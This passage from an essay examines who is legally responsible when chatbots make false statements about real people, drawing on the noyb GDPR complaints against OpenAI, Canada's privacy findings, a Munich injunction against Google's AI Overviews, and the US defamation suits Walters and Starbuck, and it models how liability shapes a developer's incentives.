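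This fits some products better than others. Green and Michel (2022) imagine a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and stands behind whatever the system writes. No one so obviously stands behind a general chatbot's answers. The developer hasn't read the answer about Kalai and warns users that answers may be wrong, and the user who asked didn't know what the answer would be. A user who copies the date into a speech asserts it only from then on.

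Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma. If a proxy only reads out a script, it is a channel for somebody else's assertion, which poorly describes a chatbot that composes its own text. If it is free to choose its words, it is itself asserting what the other person believes, so it needs the abilities in question.

These difficulties about who is speaking don't settle who owes compensation. A manufacturer can owe it for a faulty thermometer, even though the thermometer asserts nothing, and a dog's owner can owe it for a bite. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which reviews the debate on whether AI systems can be moral agents, agrees with earlier work that accountability "cannot migrate to machines". The law so far is consistent with this, since all of the disputes below are with companies.

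### A birthday that OpenAI said it couldn't correct

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It also lets people demand corrections and ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organization noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had repeatedly given a false date of birth for a public figure, a case much like Kalai's. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *meta archnemesis turns his attention to openai hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it couldn't. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block everything else about him. noyb says OpenAI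 also failed to tell him what data it had processed or where the data came from.

noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, this time in Norway. It concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as killing his children. He had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. The reply, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes it, was that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a prison sentence of 21 years. The number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct, which made the story more believable. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and to impose a fine.

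OpenAI's position that it could block false information but not correct it was too pessimistic about ChatGPT's answers, as distinct from the model's weights. By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT searched the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped repeating the murder story. The remaining dispute is over the model itself. noyb argues that false data may survive inside it, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as much as data it shows to users. That argument is stronger for an error copied from a web page than for an invented one. If the date ChatGPT gave for Schrems's birthday was only a guess, there may be no stored record to delete and no source to disclose.

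Neither complaint had led to a decision as of the latest entries in noyb's case lists. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it wasn't solely responsible for the first case, and by January 2025 a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the case, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as pending almost two and a half years after filing. The Irish commission had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025.

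Regulators may first have to decide whether the GDPR applies. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. According to the article's summary, that depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A story about Kalai fighting dragons would appear fictional, while Holmen's invented murder conviction, which included his real home town, looked factual. The GDPR's accuracy rule also requires only "every reasonable step" to fix inaccurate data, so OpenAI can argue about what is reasonable.

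Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts published their findings under Canadian law on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Office's *Backgrounder* lists insufficient warnings about inaccurate answers and the lack of an easy, effective way for everyone to correct or delete personal information. Until recently, OpenAI also hadn't assessed whether the personal information in ChatGPT's answers was accurate.

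Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that the federal commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI has six months to, among other things, explain better how users can challenge the accuracy of an answer. Such changes should help people who complain in future, but they are still aggregate correction, because explaining the procedure doesn't oblige OpenAI to accept any particular complaint.

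### Google's own words

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google (case 26 O 869/26). For certain searches, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, had falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter and went to court when they got no adequate response.

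The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* quotes The Decoder's account of the court's reasoning. A list of search results points to what other people have written, but an overview rewrites and judges the results in its own words. Here the system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies, and none of the linked pages connected the two. The court therefore treated the claims as Google's own statements and Google as directly responsible for them.

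Google argued that users could check the linked sources, and that they generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected this, because whoever makes a false statement is normally liable for it even if others could disprove it by further research. That seems right on these facts. A reader who opened the links would have found no accusation against the publishers, but also no denial, and could easily have assumed the evidence was on another page.

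In effect, the court treated Google as the principal that philosophers find hard to identify, even if nobody at Google had read the summary or agreed with it. The court didn't have to decide whether a machine can make assertions. The ruling isn't final. It is a temporary injunction, which a court grants quickly to stop harm before a full hearing, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported on 15 June that Google was contesting it.

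### Two American cases

American law adds two obstacles. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that Section 230 doesn't protect an AI company from lawsuits over false accusations in its program's output, because the company's own program composes them. If a user posts a lie on a website, the victim can at least try to sue the user, but immunity for AI output would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

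*Walters v. OpenAI* began in 2023, when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia granted the company summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial.

The judge gave several reasons, any of which could have defeated the claim. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and quickly established that the story was false, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He also hadn't shown that the story had harmed him. The judgment ended his claim in that court, but a Georgia trial court's ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

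The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over Bard, Gemini's predecessor. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he says Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

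The two rulings don't conflict. Adams only had to decide whether Starbuck's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The judge in Georgia had evidence and found it too weak. Starbuck may still lose for the same reasons as Walters, particularly if he can't show that anybody believed Bard.

He also has to prove what Google knew. His theory is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory as a way to prove actual malice. His source for it is the chatbot itself. Before any exchange of evidence, Adams wasn't willing to rule out that an AI tool can review its own programming. But the chatbot's account looks like very weak evidence, because what a model says about its own origins can be as false as its accusations against him.

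Volokh offers a more practical route. If someone tells a company that its model regularly produces a specific false statement about them, and the company doesn't promptly take reasonable steps to stop it, the company has knowingly or recklessly let the falsehood continue. For private individuals with proven losses, he argues that negligent design could be enough to make the company liable.

| Case | Latest step reported | What it decides |
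|---|---|---|
| Schrems's birthday (GDPR) | Pending in Ireland | Nothing yet |
| Holmen's murder story (GDPR) | Pending in Ireland | Nothing yet |
| Canadian investigation | Findings, 6 May 2026 | OpenAI broke privacy laws; the complaint is conditionally resolved |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Temporary injunction, which Google is contesting | Google must stop the claims for now |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI isn't liable to Walters |
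| Starbuck v. Google | Motion to dismiss denied, 24 July 2026 | The case may continue; nobody is liable yet |

### Whether a good average is a defense

A company might answer any of these people that its model is right nearly all the time. This argument is strong where liability depends on how careful the company was, because every source of information contains errors and a low error rate is good evidence that the company tried to prevent them. In Walters's case, the judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. She rejected the argument that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself, because no amount of care would then be enough.

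Other people also benefit from an accurate chatbot. If a legal rule drove it off the market, its users might turn to a less accurate source, and more people could end up with false beliefs.

But millions of correct answers to other people didn't make the false story about Holmen less damaging, and he never agreed to run that risk for their benefit. noyb similarly argues that inaccuracy may be tolerable in homework but not in information about individuals. An average can also hide poor accuracy for some groups, such as private individuals whose birthdays the model mostly guesses.

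Warnings don't help him either, because he can't control whether a reader heeds them and checks the claim. If she does, as Riehl did, little harm may follow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) add in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that companies advertise their chatbots as knowledgeable while placing disclaimers where users easily miss them. At the time of their study, OpenAI did display a notice that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people.

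Average accuracy is no longer relevant once the company knows about the error. A newspaper that prints 10,000 accurate stories a year has no excuse for leaving up one it knows is false. Likewise, a developer's accuracy before the complaint doesn't justify refusing to correct the date now.

Compensation needn't depend on blame. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions about people in a year, and ten answers contain a false story as serious as Holmen's. That is a very low rate, and the developer may have been very careful. Setting aside a tenth of a cent per answer would still raise $100,000, enough to pay each of the ten people $10,000. If the benefits to everybody else are as large as the developer's defenders say, they should easily cover this. The harder problem is screening out fraudulent claims for compensation, since anyone can prompt a model until it produces something damaging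 about themselves.

### A duty to tell the truth

Defamation law helps people whose reputations have been damaged, and the GDPR covers personal data, but neither does much about an answer that misstates a historical event or oversimplifies a scientific dispute. Wachter and colleagues call such output "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident text with subtle mistakes, missing context or misleading references. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because both experts and laypeople can miss it and the damage to shared knowledge builds up slowly.

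In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell looked for existing duties to tell the truth in EU law and found few. These mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions, and are often vague. The researchers therefore propose a new legal duty for the providers of general-purpose models and of products built on them. Providers would have to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, and draw on a plural and representative range of sources.

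The most promising legal route they found starts from a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory suggestions, even though an algorithm had produced them from other people's searches. Google's duty to act arose once it knew of the violation. The Munich court went further and treated the overview as Google's own statement from the start.

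One objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. Owain Evans and colleagues, who proposed truthfulness standards for AI in 2021, warned that political interests could capture the bodies applying those standards and use them for censorship. The democratic processes that Wachter and colleagues want might prevent this, or might make the capture look legitimate. Drawing on several sources helps with disputed questions, such as conflicting medical guidelines, but a model that used them to give two birthdays for Kalai would be no better than before.

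A general duty would probably also face constitutional objections in the United States. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and a majority of the justices did not accept that falsehood alone removes protection for speech. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to text from a model, so this objection is not decisive.

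The proposal also wouldn't help Kalai much. Careless speech harms science, education and public debate as a whole, and Wachter and colleagues concede that this harm is hard to measure. A regulator would presumably judge a provider by its general practices and error rates, so the provider could fully meet its duty even if its model gave the wrong date for Kalai every time.

### What liability changes

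Legal pressure can make a company improve its model's answers or withhold them. Defamation law penalizes false statements but not silence, so it works much like a scoring rule that penalizes errors and gives "I don't know" a score of zero.

Suppose a correct answer about a person is worth one cent to a company, and one wrong answer in 100,000 leads to a claim that costs $9,000. Each wrong answer then costs nine cents on average, so answering pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. In the earlier example, the model was right 95% of the time about 500 famous people and 65% of the time about 500 private individuals, so the company would stop answering questions about the private individuals. This would reduce the number of false birthdays from 200 to 25, but it would also remove 325 correct ones.

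The same liability also makes accuracy more valuable. Without liability, the company would earn 0.3 cents more per question by raising its accuracy on private individuals from 65% to 95%. With liability, it would earn 0.5 cents more (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), because at 65% it would refuse to answer and earn nothing. If the improvement cost 0.4 cents per question, the company would therefore make it only if it were liable. If the improvement cost 0.6 cents, the company wouldn't make it either way, and a liable company would keep refusing to answer.

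After a complaint about one person, a company has even more reason to stop its model from saying anything about that person. Filtering a name takes the company little effort, and most of the drawbacks fall on others. Schrems's case shows the same incentive, since OpenAI said the only remedy it could offer was to block everything about him.

There is little evidence from real cases, and it mostly points toward filters and refusals. For example, OpenAI filtered Brian Hood's name after he threatened to sue. Engadget reports that, in Canada, OpenAI has to test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. Refusal is desirable there because the aim is privacy, so a correct birth date would be as unwelcome as a false one.

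There are also some signs of improvement. Web search stopped ChatGPT from repeating the murder story about Holmen, but OpenAI had many commercial reasons to add search, and noyb doesn't show that legal pressure played a part. The Canadian investigation, open since 2023, found that OpenAI had only recently begun to assess the accuracy of personal information. That timing is more suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the investigation caused the change.

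There is better data on the effects of liability in medicine. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients can't sue military hospitals for negligent care but other patients can. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. When patients could sue, doctors apparently did more without getting better results. With chatbots, by contrast, the cautious choice is usually to do less, and a developer can change millions of answers at once.

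A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect several hundred complaints about false statements, some with a legal threat and some without, and ask each new version of the model the same questions. They would record whether it repeated the falsehood, refused to answer or answered correctly, and whether it still answered other questions about the person correctly. There seems to be no published study of this kind.
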